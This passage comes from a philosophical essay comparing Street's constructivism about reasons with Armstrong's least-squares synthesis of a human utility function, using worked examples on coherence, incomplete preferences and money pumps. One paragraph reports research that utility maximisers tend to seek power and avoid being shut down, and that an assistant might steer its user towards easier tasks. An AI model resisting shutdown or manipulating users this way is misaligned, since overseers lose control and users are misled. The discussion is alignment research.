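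Street can easily describe both people, because how strong a reason someone takes a fact to be is part of the content of their judgment, while how firmly they hold that judgment is a separate fact about them. Armstrong's formula could be changed to make the same distinction. Jiang and colleagues already use separate numbers for how strongly someone prefers one alternative and for the weight of the comparison. However, the machine would then have to find two quantities in a person's mental model instead of one. Armstrong's robot example is a small step towards this. The robot's answers vary with the wording of the question, so each of its preferences has an average weight and a standard deviation, though the basic synthesis uses only the average.

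Weights also need a common unit. Armstrong leaves open whether to normalise preferences by a fixed rule or by finding mental models in which the person trades one preference off against another. A reader of the robot example pointed out that people have trouble using a scale consistently when values differ by several orders of magnitude, and may not realise it. Another reader suggested using gambles to compare three outcomes at a time. If someone is indifferent between certain ice cream and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of chocolate cake and a 20 percent chance of going hungry, then the difference in utility between cake and hunger is 1.25 times the difference between ice cream and hunger. The same reader added that this works for a rational agent but not necessarily for a human.

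### Every preference leaves a trace

Minimising energy is a weighted least-squares fit, the standard method for drawing a line through scattered points. Here it fits a utility function to the gaps in utility that the preferences specify. The solution is easy to compute, and among outcomes that the preferences connect, directly or through other outcomes, it is unique except for the choice of zero point.

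Squaring the errors also means that every preference with a positive weight moves the result at least slightly towards the gap it specifies, unless the others already produce exactly that gap. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero error. If a function matches most preferences exactly, moving it slightly towards a conflicting preference barely increases the penalties for the others and reduces the penalty for the conflicting one by much more.

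This results from minimising squared errors. Suppose the preference for A over C has weight 0.9 and the other two have weight 1. Least squares puts A and C 1.29 apart. If the machine minimised absolute errors instead, it would put them exactly 2 apart, as if the direct preference did not exist. Jiang and colleagues discuss minimising absolute errors as a way to make a ranking more robust. Armstrong could have chosen either method, and the choice determines whether a minority preference has a small effect on the result or none.

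For Street, a judgment that fails scrutiny gives a person no reason at all. If the employer who dislikes an applicant's accent is mistaken by her own standards, her dislike gives her no reason to turn him down. Before any adjustment for meta-preferences, a least-squares fit would still leave her with a slight preference for turning him down. Minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones could remove that preference, but only because heavier preferences outweighed it. Neither method tests the preference against her other judgments, as Street's scrutiny does.

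Some energy usually remains after the fit (⅓ in the Saturday example). DavidHolmes, a mathematician who commented on several of Armstrong's posts, explains why in *Categorial preferences and utility functions* (2019). A utility function can reproduce a set of strengths exactly only if they sum to zero around every closed path, where a step taken backwards counts as negative. Going from A to B, on to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no exact fit exists, and least squares divides the discrepancy equally among the three steps. The person's ordering is consistent here and only the strengths conflict. Preferences that themselves ran in a circle would produce a larger discrepancy.

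Jiang and colleagues regard the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is large, there may be no sensible single ranking. They also distinguish inconsistencies among three options from those that appear only in longer loops. Suppose food lovers disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Then the ranking of the two groups is trustworthy, although the rankings within them aren't. Jiang and colleagues note that one person who judges by several criteria can be inconsistent in the same way as a group. Armstrong's procedure outputs U_H without such a certificate, but the machine could easily supply one, and it would be worth having before anything acted on U_H.

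For preferences about the sort of person one is, Armstrong suggests using a smoothed version of the minimum instead. Suppose a man wants to be a good father and a good doctor. A life in which he scores 9 as a doctor and 1 as a father totals 10, which beats the total of 8 for a life in which he scores 4 at each. The minimum ranks the second life higher, since brilliance at work can't make up for neglecting his children. Armstrong's robot has a preference with this structure. It wants to sort at least as much as a second robot in the same room, so its own work has priority until it catches up. After that, it doesn't matter which robot does the sorting. Armstrong thinks the person's own mental exchange rates should ultimately determine which rule to use.

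### Objections to the formalisation

Several objections concern what the machine should count as one preference. DavidHolmes, the reader who asked about worlds that differ in the position of an atom, gave a numerical example. An early version of the model spaced the outcomes in each chain evenly around zero. With A < B < C < D in one chain and X < Y < Z in another, D scores 3 and Z scores 2. If we add two near-copies of X, ranked just below it, the second chain has five members and Z rises to 4, overtaking D even though nothing about Z or D has changed. Holmes used this to illustrate his earlier worry that near-copies could shift one set of outcomes relative to another when no preference connects the two. Armstrong's low-weight preference for the trivial differences restores the original order, but the machine has to identify which differences are trivial.

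A reader of *Toy model piece #4* (2019) asked how to represent preferring apples to both bananas and peaches, which the formalism in that post cannot express as one preference. Armstrong said he would split it in two. Splitting it affects the result, because each comparison then contributes twice as much to the average energy as it would in a single preference with two pairs. Counting can matter even when nobody disputes what the person prefers. In the Saturday example, if two questions drew out the same preference for A over C and the machine entered it twice, the gap between A and C would fall from 1.33 to 1.2. Armstrong expects machine learning to group such duplicates first, so the fit depends on how well they are grouped. Street's account is less exposed to this problem, since stating a judgment twice does not give anyone an extra reason.

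Another reader doubted that strengths were needed, because an agent just takes the option at the top of its ranking. Holmes agreed that only the top option matters, but said that strengths help determine which option that is when an agent combines several preferences. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, shows that no rule for merging several rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions if it uses only their order. Information about strength offers a way around this. Holmes also worried that without strengths the result would depend on how finely someone divided up the world. His reply seems right, but it makes the quality of the weights even more important.

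### Utility functions fitted to real choices

Jiang and colleagues tested their version of the fit on real data, including Netflix film ratings, but they ranked films for a whole population of viewers. The closest recent work on individual agents concerns language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether one utility function could account for the choices. They found that the choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. Their fit uses the models' answers, whereas Armstrong wants to start from what goes on inside a person's head.

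The method also obtains strengths differently. It gives every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities and treats each choice as a draw from two curves, with the higher draw winning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a simple version in which all the curves have the same width σ, which it sets to 1. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / (σ√2))

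where μ is the centre of an outcome's curve and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A gap of 1 between the centres means that the model picks the better outcome about 76 percent of the time. The computer searches for the values of μ that make the observed choices most likely. It doesn't need every pair: *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* fits 500 concepts with 12,500 comparisons, about a tenth of the possible number. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) instead covers all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios and asks about each pair ten times, so that the proportion of answers gives a direct estimate of the probability.

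The bell-curve method counts a preference as strong if the model expresses it reliably, whereas Armstrong's weights reflect how much the preference matters to the person. Someone offered the same train ticket for £20 or £19 will take the cheaper one every time but hardly care. Armstrong would give that preference a very low weight, but the bell-curve method, using those choices alone, would give the two tickets very different utilities. Applying the method to people would require other evidence of how much each comparison matters to them.

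A utility function that fits well may also be a poor guide to what an agent will do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted 28 utility rankings, and each predicted more than 85 percent of the choices held back for testing. The experimenters then gave models matched tasks in which a winning entry would supposedly pay for an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low. Judges compared the quality of the work in 8,400 pairs of prompts, and the study reports a gap between the fitted utilities and behaviour. Armstrong could accept this gap more easily than most, since he never defined preferences by behaviour, but it makes it harder to check a fitted function by watching what the agent does.

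The context of a question also affects the answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models rank countries differently when deployed in different contexts, and repeated the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues in several contexts with 50 of the original 510 outcomes. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions the use of a single ranking more directly. It collected models' judgments about which of two jokes is funnier, whom to save in a moral dilemma, and factual comparisons such as city populations, and concluded that several underlying orderings predict the choices better than one. If people are like this, a single U_H would average over standards that a person applies separately, and the energy left after the fit would be one of the few signs of this.

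## Two standards of coherence

Street and Armstrong require different kinds of coherence, and a person can have either without the other. Street requires only constitutive coherence, the logical and means-end consistency without which a person's attitudes would not count as normative judgments. Armstrong requires axiomatic coherence, which is conformity to the axioms that let a utility function represent someone's preferences. U_H ranks every pair of outcomes, although the preferences behind it usually have gaps and often conflict.

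### The traveller who sees no reason to fly

In her 2008 paper, Street imagines a traveller who says she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately. A conclusive reason settles what to do because no other consideration outweighs it. The traveller knows that flying is the only way to get there. With all this clearly in mind, she says she has no reason whatsoever to get on a plane.

In the passages that Yair Levy quotes in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, Street holds that the traveller has not made a normative judgment at all, whereas most people would say that she is mistaken about her reasons. If someone describes a man as a married bachelor, we suspect that the speaker doesn't understand the word "bachelor" rather than that he has a surprising view about bachelors. Street thinks that part of taking oneself to have conclusive reason for an end is taking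 oneself to have some reason for the means it requires, so the traveller's words do not express that judgment about her end.

This verdict applies only to people who hold both attitudes at once, in full awareness. A traveller who hasn't realised that she must fly to get to Rome still judges that she has reason to go there, and she has a reason to fly without knowing it. On Street's account, she has implicitly judged that she has reason to take the necessary means, "whatever those may be".

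Desires do not carry the same commitment as judgments about reasons. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post on Street's paper, recounts her example of a man who will die of a diseased leg unless surgeons amputate it. If he judges that he has reason to stay alive, he has a reason to have the operation. But he can want to live and want to keep the leg, and neither desire is defective. The blogger adds in the comments that this contrast depends on treating desires as passing conscious whims, and that a richer notion of desire would come close to what Street means by a reason for action.

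Armstrong's partial preferences, like the man's desires, can conflict without disqualifying each other. The machine can record both that he prefers living to dying and that he prefers keeping the leg to losing it, and the synthesis trades them off later. Constitutive coherence therefore limits what can enter a person's standpoint in Street's theory, while axiomatic coherence limits only the output of Armstrong's procedure.

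Street's requirement is also quite weak, because it covers only necessary means. If either of two flights to Rome would do, neither is necessary, so the principle gives the traveller a reason to take one of them but no reason to take the earlier one in particular. Levy considers extending the principle to sufficient means and finds that it then gives people too many reasons. Someone who ought to relieve her hunger would have a reason to eat lunch and also a reason to kill herself, since either would end the hunger. One standard defence is that she does have a reason to kill herself, but one too weak to mention. Levy thinks this defence is awkward for Street, because a woman who enjoys her life may firmly judge that she has no reason at all to kill herself, and a weak derived reason would then override one of her deepest judgments. A utility function avoids the problem by scoring each option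 according to its outcome. Both flights score well and suicide scores badly, so nobody has to decide whether there is a tiny reason for suicide.

Street's treatment of the traveller also implies that her declaration does not even give her a reason to go to Rome, because she has made no genuine judgment from which a reason could follow. Levy argues that this leaves some confused people with fewer reasons than they seem to have.

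### From judging to having a reason

The Rome case is about what it takes to make a judgment, but Street wants a conclusion about what reasons people have. In *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker reconstructs her route in four numbered steps:

- C1: If a person judges that she has conclusive reason to do something, judges that a further act is a necessary means to it, and attends to the matter in full awareness, then she judges that she has a reason to perform the further act.
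- C2: If she judges that she has conclusive reason to do something, and the further act really is a necessary means, then by her own lights she has a reason to perform it, whether or not she knows that it is necessary.
- C3: Under the same conditions as in C2, the judgment that she has a reason to perform the further act withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other normative judgments.
- C4: Under the same conditions, she has a reason to perform it.

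C1 describes what someone who is thinking clearly will judge. C2 extends this to facts the person doesn't know. C3 restates C2 in Street's terminology, in which having a reason by one's own lights is the same as having a reason by the standards that one's own judgments set. C4 applies Street's definition of a reason.

Berker doubts that C1 is quite true. A defendant might have conclusive reason to stay silent only because anything she said would damage her, although nothing counts in favour of silence itself. She could then judge that she has conclusive reason to stay silent without judging that she has any reason to do so. He sets this problem aside because it shows at most that C1 needs rewording.

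Berker's main objection is to the move from C3 to C4, and he supports it by rewriting the steps so that one person makes judgments about another. Suppose a mother judges that her son has conclusive reason to become a doctor, and he can't become one without studying chemistry. Her judgment that he has a reason to study chemistry then withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgments. It plainly doesn't follow that he has such a reason, so withstanding scrutiny from someone's standpoint isn't enough to make a judgment true. To reach C4 in the original case, Street needs the premise that each person's own standpoint determines that person's reasons. Berker says that supporting this premise takes a substantive normative intuition, but he doesn't say the premise is false.

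Street denies that she relies on any such intuition. In a passage Berker quotes, she describes her work as descriptive analysis that appeals only to "intuitions about what is and isn't recognizably a case of valuing". She could add that the mother's case is not a counterexample, since her definition ties the son's reasons to his own judgments. But she would still have to explain why we should prefer that definition to one that ties his reasons to his mother's judgments.

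Southwood, in *Constructivism About Reasons*, distinguishes normative from constitutive explanations. A normative explanation derives some truths about reasons from others, as when Rawls derives truths about justice from a general requirement of impartiality. A constitutive explanation identifies what being a reason consists in, and it cannot include any truths about reasons. Southwood classifies Street's theory as constitutive. This supports her description of the theory, but Berker's objection is also about how anyone could know that it is correct. People assess a definition like Street's partly by considering what it implies about someone like Caligula, and their reactions to Caligula are normative intuitions. Street's definition may therefore contain no normative premise, even though Berker is right that her case for it needs one.

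In *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, Schwartz and Velasco (2018) think the status of constructivism is unclear partly because it lacks a clear account of what words such as "reason" and "ought" mean. They start from Street's informal idea of what follows from a practical point of view and propose a more exact meaning for "ought", on which our practical commitments still make normative claims true.

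### What a utility function requires

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that a utility function can represent a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, if those preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. With a finite number of outcomes and no risk, these two axioms are enough to assign the outcomes numbers that reproduce the person's ranking.

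The other two axioms concern risk. Continuity implies that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Independence requires that her preference between two options stay the same when each is combined with the same chance of a third. If she prefers a week in Rome to a week in Paris, she must also prefer a 50 percent chance of Rome to a 50 percent chance of Paris when the alternative is staying at home.

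These axioms give the numbers a meaning. If U(A) = 1 and U(C) = 0, then U(B) = p, and the value of any gamble between A and C is

U(gamble) = p × U(A) + (1 − p) × U(C)

Armstrong's least-energy method gives every outcome a number based on the strengths of partial preferences, not on choices between gambles. The partial preferences need not satisfy any of the axioms. Numbers are always completely and transitively ordered, so U_H satisfies the first two axioms however incoherent the person is. If a machine then maximises the expected value of U_H, its choices between gambles satisfy the other two as well.

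But the machine would then be using the numbers to choose between gambles, which nobody asked the person about. In the earlier example of how to spend a Saturday evening, the concert had a utility of ⅔, the dinner 0 and the film −⅔. A machine that maximised expected utility would therefore be indifferent between the dinner for certain and a coin toss between the concert and the film. A cautious person with the same preferences among the three evenings might much prefer the certain dinner. U_H would satisfy the axioms but misrepresent her attitude to risk.

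### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a woman could become a lawyer or a cellist. She sees good reasons for each and has thought about it for months, but she doesn't prefer either. Raising the lawyer's salary from £60,000 to £61,000 doesn't make her choose law, although she would rather be a lawyer on the higher salary than on the lower one. If she had thought the two careers equally good, the raise would have decided the matter. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a preferential gap, where someone neither prefers one option nor regards them as equally good. Their example is someone who must choose between living in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments that found people have incomplete preferences, and they conclude that a utility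 function can at best approximate what people prefer.

The woman's preferences violate completeness, but she seems to meet Street's standard. She judges that the security of a legal career is a reason to choose law and that the pleasure of playing is a reason to choose music, and these judgments don't contradict each other. She also doesn't reject the means to anything she judges she has conclusive reason to do. On Street's account, she has no conclusive reason to choose one career over the other unless her other judgments give her one.

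The source of the gap could matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps that a person could close in exactly one way, perhaps by learning or reflecting more, from those she could close in several ways and those she cannot close at all. If the woman's other judgments already favour music and she hasn't noticed, Street can say that the woman has most reason to choose music. If several answers would fit her judgments equally well, or none would, then on Street's view there is no further fact about which career the woman has most reason to choose. The synthesis gives both careers a number in all of these cases.

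Transitivity is a harder case. The encyclopedia describes someone choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is more attractive and she has no preference between the balls of the other colours. Similarly, she prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Her preferences run in a circle, but she can explain each of them by a feature of the boxes.

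The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that transitivity is part of what "prefer" means, just as it is part of what "longer than" means. If he was right, the woman with the ornaments doesn't really have circular preferences, much as Street's traveller doesn't really judge that she has reason to go to Rome. At least one of the axioms would then be a constitutive standard. But Davidson's claim is less convincing than Street's verdict on the traveller, because we can easily understand why someone would choose as this woman does from each pair of boxes, whereas it is hard to understand what the traveller could have in mind. Completeness is a clearer difference between the two standards, since it is hard to see why someone would have to rank every possible outcome to prefer anything.

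Independence can also conflict with judgments that seem coherent. A mother with one theatre ticket and two children is indifferent between giving it to her son and giving it to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If both outcomes have utility u, the coin toss has utility ½u + ½u = u, so no utility function defined only over who gets the ticket can rank the toss higher. The mother judges that fairness is a reason to toss the coin, and Street's formal standard gives us no grounds to object. A defender of the axioms can redescribe the outcomes so that winning the ticket in a fair toss is different from just receiving it. Armstrong can do this easily because his situations can include history. But then whether someone violates the axiom depends on how finely we describe what she cares about.

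People can also satisfy the axioms and fail Street's test. Suppose the traveller has a complete and transitive ranking that puts flying to Rome above staying at home. A utility function can represent this ranking even if she insists that she has no reason to board the plane. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the related point that one can describe almost any behaviour as maximising some utility function. Even an agent that does nothing maximises a function that gives doing nothing the highest score.

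### Whether gaps make an agent exploitable

If the standards differ this much, Armstrong needs a reason to impose the stricter one. A common argument is that anyone who violates the axioms can be exploited, and its best-known version is the money pump. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any exchange she prefers. She starts with A and pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that she can rank stamps and money together, and that each exchange is still worth paying for, however much she has already paid.

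A similar argument applies to gaps. Suppose the woman choosing a career has an offer to be a lawyer at £61,000. Since she doesn't prefer it to being a cellist, she can exchange it for a place in an orchestra without going against her preferences. Someone then offers her a job as a lawyer at £60,000 in exchange for the orchestra place, and she can accept that without going against them either. She ends up with an offer she ranks below the one she started with.

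Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* presents arguments of this sort as examples of a large family of "coherence theorems" that explain why agents should maximise expected utility. Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 with *There are no coherence theorems*. He defines a coherence theorem as one stating that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if it is worse than some other strategy available to the agent. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result doesn't qualify, because it assumes the axioms and doesn't show what happens to an agent that violates them.

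The woman can protect herself without ranking the two careers. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, Thornley observes that the argument for completeness fails if agents refuse any offer worse than something they have already turned down. Once the woman has given up the job at £61,000, she will not accept the one at £60,000. The philosopher Petersen has since turned this into a formal rule and shown that agents with incomplete preferences who follow it cannot be money-pumped. This matters for the other three axioms too, because the most extensive defence of the axioms, by Johan Gustafsson, uses a money pump to establish completeness and then relies on completeness to argue for the rest.

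A drawback of the rule is that the woman has to remember what she turned down, because her choice depends on it. She might accept the job at £60,000 if she had started in the orchestra and never received the better offer. Gustafsson rejects this dependence. He holds that what it is rational to do now depends only on the options still open, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the success of Petersen's rule is evidence against the principle. This seems reasonable, since the past's influence on a choice is hardly a defect if it prevents the loss.

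One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the same reasoning would imply there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because nobody has proved that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem always hold. Thornley answered that he was using earlier writers' definition of a coherence theorem, and that nothing satisfies it. The disagreement is partly about what to call a theorem, but the comparison with Arrow is not quite fair, because Arrow's theorem shows what follows from certain conditions, while people invoked coherence theorems to show that agents must satisfy the conditions. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the disputed claim more precisely, proves that it is false in general, and considers variations on it.

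Coherence arguments may still support a weaker claim. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that they imply pressure on agents to pursue particular outcomes consistently. An agent can be under pressure to become more coherent even if it could in principle avoid exploitation in another way. But this pressure would not justify requiring completeness from the start.

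Exploitation plays a different role in Street's theory. If the stamp collector judges that she has reason not to waste money, she has reason to avoid being money-pumped and to change her preferences or how she chooses. That reason comes from what she values, so a collector who was happy to pay for the pleasure of each exchange would not have it. It also would not make the axioms part of what valuing is.

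### Stability and portability

Armstrong wants a utility function mainly for stability, and he argues for this without mentioning exploitation. An agent that can rewrite its own goals will use its present goals to decide whether to do so. If it maximises a utility function U, a successor with a different function will usually achieve less by the standard of U, so the agent has a reason to keep U.

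Incomplete preferences provide less protection against change. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B. A successor that always chose A, or always chose B, would never choose an option that the present agent ranks below an available alternative. The agent therefore has no clear reason to resist either change, and circumstances could determine how the gaps in its preferences are filled. This reconstruction goes beyond what Armstrong claims to prove, but it would explain why he expects a random walk if designers don't choose a form for human preferences.

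The drift has limits, however. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many decision theorists require only that an agent's preferences could be extended into a coherent complete ranking. An agent whose gaps closed at random in this way would lose none of its original preferences, and it could resist the closing if it preferred to keep the gaps.

Some gaps in a person's preferences seem worth keeping. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that steer people who have no settled preference into particular careers because designers programmed the systems to treat those careers as best. If U_H gives law a slightly higher number than music, a machine that maximises U_H can increase it by nudging the woman towards law. Choosing the number carefully in advance would make this influence less arbitrary but would not remove it.

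Stability is also an advantage only if the utility function is good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite results showing that, for a wide range of utility functions, maximisers tend to seek power over their surroundings and avoid letting their creators shut them down. They propose using gaps in preferences to prevent something similar. If an assistant earns points for completing whatever tasks its user sets, and it maximises its total across all tasks, it has an incentive to persuade the user to set easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest instead that the assistant should have complete preferences among the ways things could go under any fixed schedule of tasks, but no preferences between different schedules. It would then try to do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. They adapt this idea from Thornley's work on agents that don't resist being shut down. They acknowledge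 that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a system at scale, and they don't claim that a fully coherent agent can't be made safe.

Armstrong's other reason is that utility functions are easy to transfer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that utility functions are useful largely because they are compact. A list of all a person's comparisons between complete histories of the universe would be enormous and would give little guidance in new cases. But there are other compact representations, such as an interval-valued utility function, which gives each outcome a range of numbers and ranks two outcomes only if their ranges don't overlap. If being a lawyer at £60,000 has the range 60 to 80 and being a cellist has the range 55 to 75, the function leaves them unranked, even after a small rise in the lawyer's salary. The function would need an extra rule to rank the lawyer's job at the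 two salaries, because those ranges also overlap, but it would be almost as easy to transfer as an ordinary utility function.

An ordinary utility function can also be hard to use once someone has transferred it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a function that ranks a road network more highly if some route through all its towns costs less than a certain amount. The function takes one sentence to describe, but checking whether such a route exists can require an impractical amount of computation. They cite a proof that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly work out choices that both satisfy the axioms and maximise the function. An agent with such a function would have to approximate, so it might not behave like a coherent maximiser.

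### Why anyone should care about either standard

Street holds that constitutive coherence is part of what valuing is, and she doesn't defend it by its benefits. David Enoch raises a difficulty for views that, like hers, try to derive norms from the nature of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being that lacks the features essential to agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible. If told that it is not an agent, the shmagent can ask why it should want to be one. Street's traveller could similarly reply that she may not have made a "judgment" about Rome, but she has done something very like it that carries no commitment about means, and she sees no reason to prefer making a judgment.

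Street answers that it makes no sense to ask whether one has reason to value anything, because the question sets aside every judgment that could supply a standard for what counts as a reason. This is less persuasive in the case of a grieving man who wonders whether anything is worth caring about. He seems to understand his question, even if he can't say what would count as an answer. Street could reply that he still accepts some standards without noticing, but she would need evidence for this beyond the fact that her theory requires it.

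*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* offers a more modest reply, that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This reply suits Street especially well. Korsgaard wants to show that everyone has moral reasons, so a being who can opt out of agency is a serious problem for her. Street doesn't claim that a being that values nothing has reasons, so she can accept that a complete shmagent has none.

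The traveller is a harder case because she is only partly a shmagent. She makes plans, feels motivated by them, and in most of her life accepts the means to her ends. Street has to distinguish judgments from states that merely resemble them, and real people may have both. Armstrong does not need this distinction, because a partial preference only has to rank situations in someone's mental model.

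Armstrong can also say that U_H should satisfy the axioms because designers want the result to be stable and easy to transfer. But the woman with two possible careers may not share the designers' purposes. By Street's standard, she has a reason to accept a complete ranking of her options if it is a necessary means to something she judges she has conclusive reason to pursue, such as having a machine that reliably helps her. Petersen's rule and interval-valued functions suggest that a machine might be able to help her reliably without such a ranking.

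## How each procedure resolves a conflict

Street resolves a conflict between two of a person's judgments by asking which is more deeply the person's own and treating the other as mistaken. Armstrong's synthesis instead assigns utilities that come as close as possible to satisfying both of two conflicting partial preferences. The methods usually agree when one attitude is much stronger than the other, but in many conflicts neither is much stronger.

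### The more deeply held judgment

In *Applications in Metaethics*, Berker describes one of Street's examples. Beth judges that she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. She has a fatal peanut allergy and doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts.

Beth can have some reason to eat the chili and some reason not to, since neither has to be conclusive. The difficulty is working out what she has conclusive reason to do. If conclusive reason to pursue an end entails conclusive reason to take the necessary means, then Beth has conclusive reason both to eat the chili and to leave it alone, which is a contradiction.

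On Berker's reconstruction, Street avoids this by extending conclusive reason from an end to the necessary means only if taking the means does not conflict with anything the person more deeply judges that she has reason to do. A judgment's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and "how close to the center of her total web of normative judgments" it lies. As Levy explains in *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, a deep judgment supports many of the person's other judgments and gets support from them. Beth's judgment about her life supports her plans for her work and her children, while very little depends on her judgment about the chili. She therefore has conclusive reason not to eat it, and her judgment to the contrary is mistaken. Her liking for chili may still give her some reason to eat it.

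Berker thinks this condition radically changes Street's theory. Street claims to rely only on intuitions about what counts as valuing something. But those intuitions don't establish that depth should settle Beth's conflict, or that strength and centrality are the right measures of depth. Berker concludes that Street now needs substantive normative intuitions even to explain what withstanding scrutiny is.

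In a footnote, Street anticipates the complaint that giving priority to deep judgments adds an extra value. She replies that it does not, because the question is about this agent's reasons and the agent is "in an important sense, to be identified with" what she values most strongly and centrally. Berker answers that this reply assumes a person's identity determines her reasons, which is itself a substantive claim.

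Berker seems right about this, because other rules would also make the answer depend on the particular person. Suppose a man who has served his church for forty years loses his faith over a single week. His old commitments may still be the most central, since his friendships, his work and his habits of thought all developed around them. A rule that favoured his recent judgments would give him different reasons, but they would still be his. Street therefore needs some justification for choosing depth over recency beyond the fact that the question is about this man.

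Street's definition tests a judgment against the person's *other* judgments, but Berker points out that she should drop the word "other", since the strength and centrality of the judgment being tested now affect the result too. Berker adds that it becomes misleading to say a person's standpoint entails her reasons. In logic, adding a premise can't undo an entailment, but under the depth rule, a new and deeper judgment can remove a conclusive reason that the person's earlier judgments gave her. This is closer to weighing evidence than to deducing a consequence, and it brings Street nearer to Armstrong than her definition suggests.

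### Beth's preferences in the synthesis

Armstrong doesn't discuss Beth, so the weights here are invented and the arithmetic just applies his formula. Let her preference for eating the chili have weight 1 and her preference for a long life weight 10. If g is the utility of abstaining minus the utility of eating, the energy is

(1 + g)² + 10 × (10 − g)²

which is smallest when g = 9. Whenever two preferences directly oppose each other like this, the gap is the difference between their weights. The synthesis therefore also tells Beth to leave the chili alone.

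This calculation treats both preferences as comparisons between eating and abstaining, but a partial preference compares situations that differ in only one respect. Beth prefers chili to no chili given the same length of life, and a long life to a short one given the same lunch. There are then four possible worlds:

| World | Utility |
|---|---|
| Chili and a long life | 11 |
| No chili and a long life | 10 |
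| Chili and an early death | 1 |
| No chili and an early death | 0 |

These numbers satisfy both preferences exactly, so no energy remains. Because this bowl contains peanuts, Beth can't reach the first world by eating it, and she has to choose between worlds with utilities of 10 and 1. The gap is 9 again, but a machine can also learn from this version that a bowl of chili without peanuts would be best for her.

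The philosopher Frank Jackson analysed inner conflict in much the same way. *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, by Feldman and Hazlett, describes his example of someone who would like wine with dinner but has exercises to mark afterwards. Jackson takes the desire for wine to be a preference for the evening with wine over the same evening without it. This is consistent with ranking an evening of marking above both, so the two desires don't really conflict. Feldman and Hazlett accept that some conflicts are like this but deny that all are.

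The weights also determine how much risk a machine would take for Beth. Suppose it maximises expected utility and there is a probability p that the chili contains peanuts. Eating is worth 11 − 10p and abstaining is worth 10, so the machine would serve her the chili whenever the chance of killing her was below 10 percent. Hardly anyone would accept that, and a sensible answer would require weighting her life thousands or millions of times more heavily than her lunch. Street's rule gives the deeper judgment priority without such a number, but it doesn't determine how small a risk Beth could reasonably ignore unless she has further judgments about risk.

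### A hundred small preferences

Now suppose the machine has recorded a hundred preferences for eating the chili over abstaining, each with weight 1. The best value of g is

g = (10² − 100 × 1²) / (10 + 100) = 0

so they exactly cancel Beth's preference for a long life. Adding one more would tip the result towards eating. The weights enter as squares because each one does two jobs in the formula. This gives strong preferences more protection than Armstrong's earlier additive method, under which ten small preferences would have been enough.

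His procedure groups similar preferences before combining them, which could help Beth, but only if the machine identifies repeated entries and doesn't count them as extra strength. If the hundred entries all record that she finds chili tasty, the machine could replace them with a single preference of weight 1, and the gap would return to 9. But if it added up their weights, she would have a preference of weight 100 for the chili, and eating it would come out ahead by 90.

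Grouping the features doesn't help either if the attractions of lunch really are different. Beth may like the smell, the warmth, the company and the break from work. If the machine treats each as a separate feature worth 1, ten of them add up to the value it assigns to her long life. Merging them just to avoid this result would be wrong.

Beth's preference for staying alive is better protected if the machine also asks what she would do with a long life. She may want to see her children grow up, finish a book and visit Japan, all of which require her to be alive. Together, these preferences would probably outweigh the pleasures of one lunch. For Street, a judgment is central partly because many others depend on it, so counting these preferences would capture some of that centrality. But the count depends on which questions the machine asks, and it would still get the wrong answer if it asked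 a hundred questions about lunch and only one about the rest of Beth's life.

Under Street's rule, small judgments probably can't accumulate in this way. Each of Beth's judgments about lunch is shallower than her judgment about her life, so each gives way to it, however many there are. This is the right result for Beth, but it would be wrong for a man with one moderately deep reason to stay in his job and dozens of small reasons to leave. Street could say that the man also judges the small reasons to be weighty together. But if he has never considered them together, it is less clear that he has made that judgment.

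### Soup or salad

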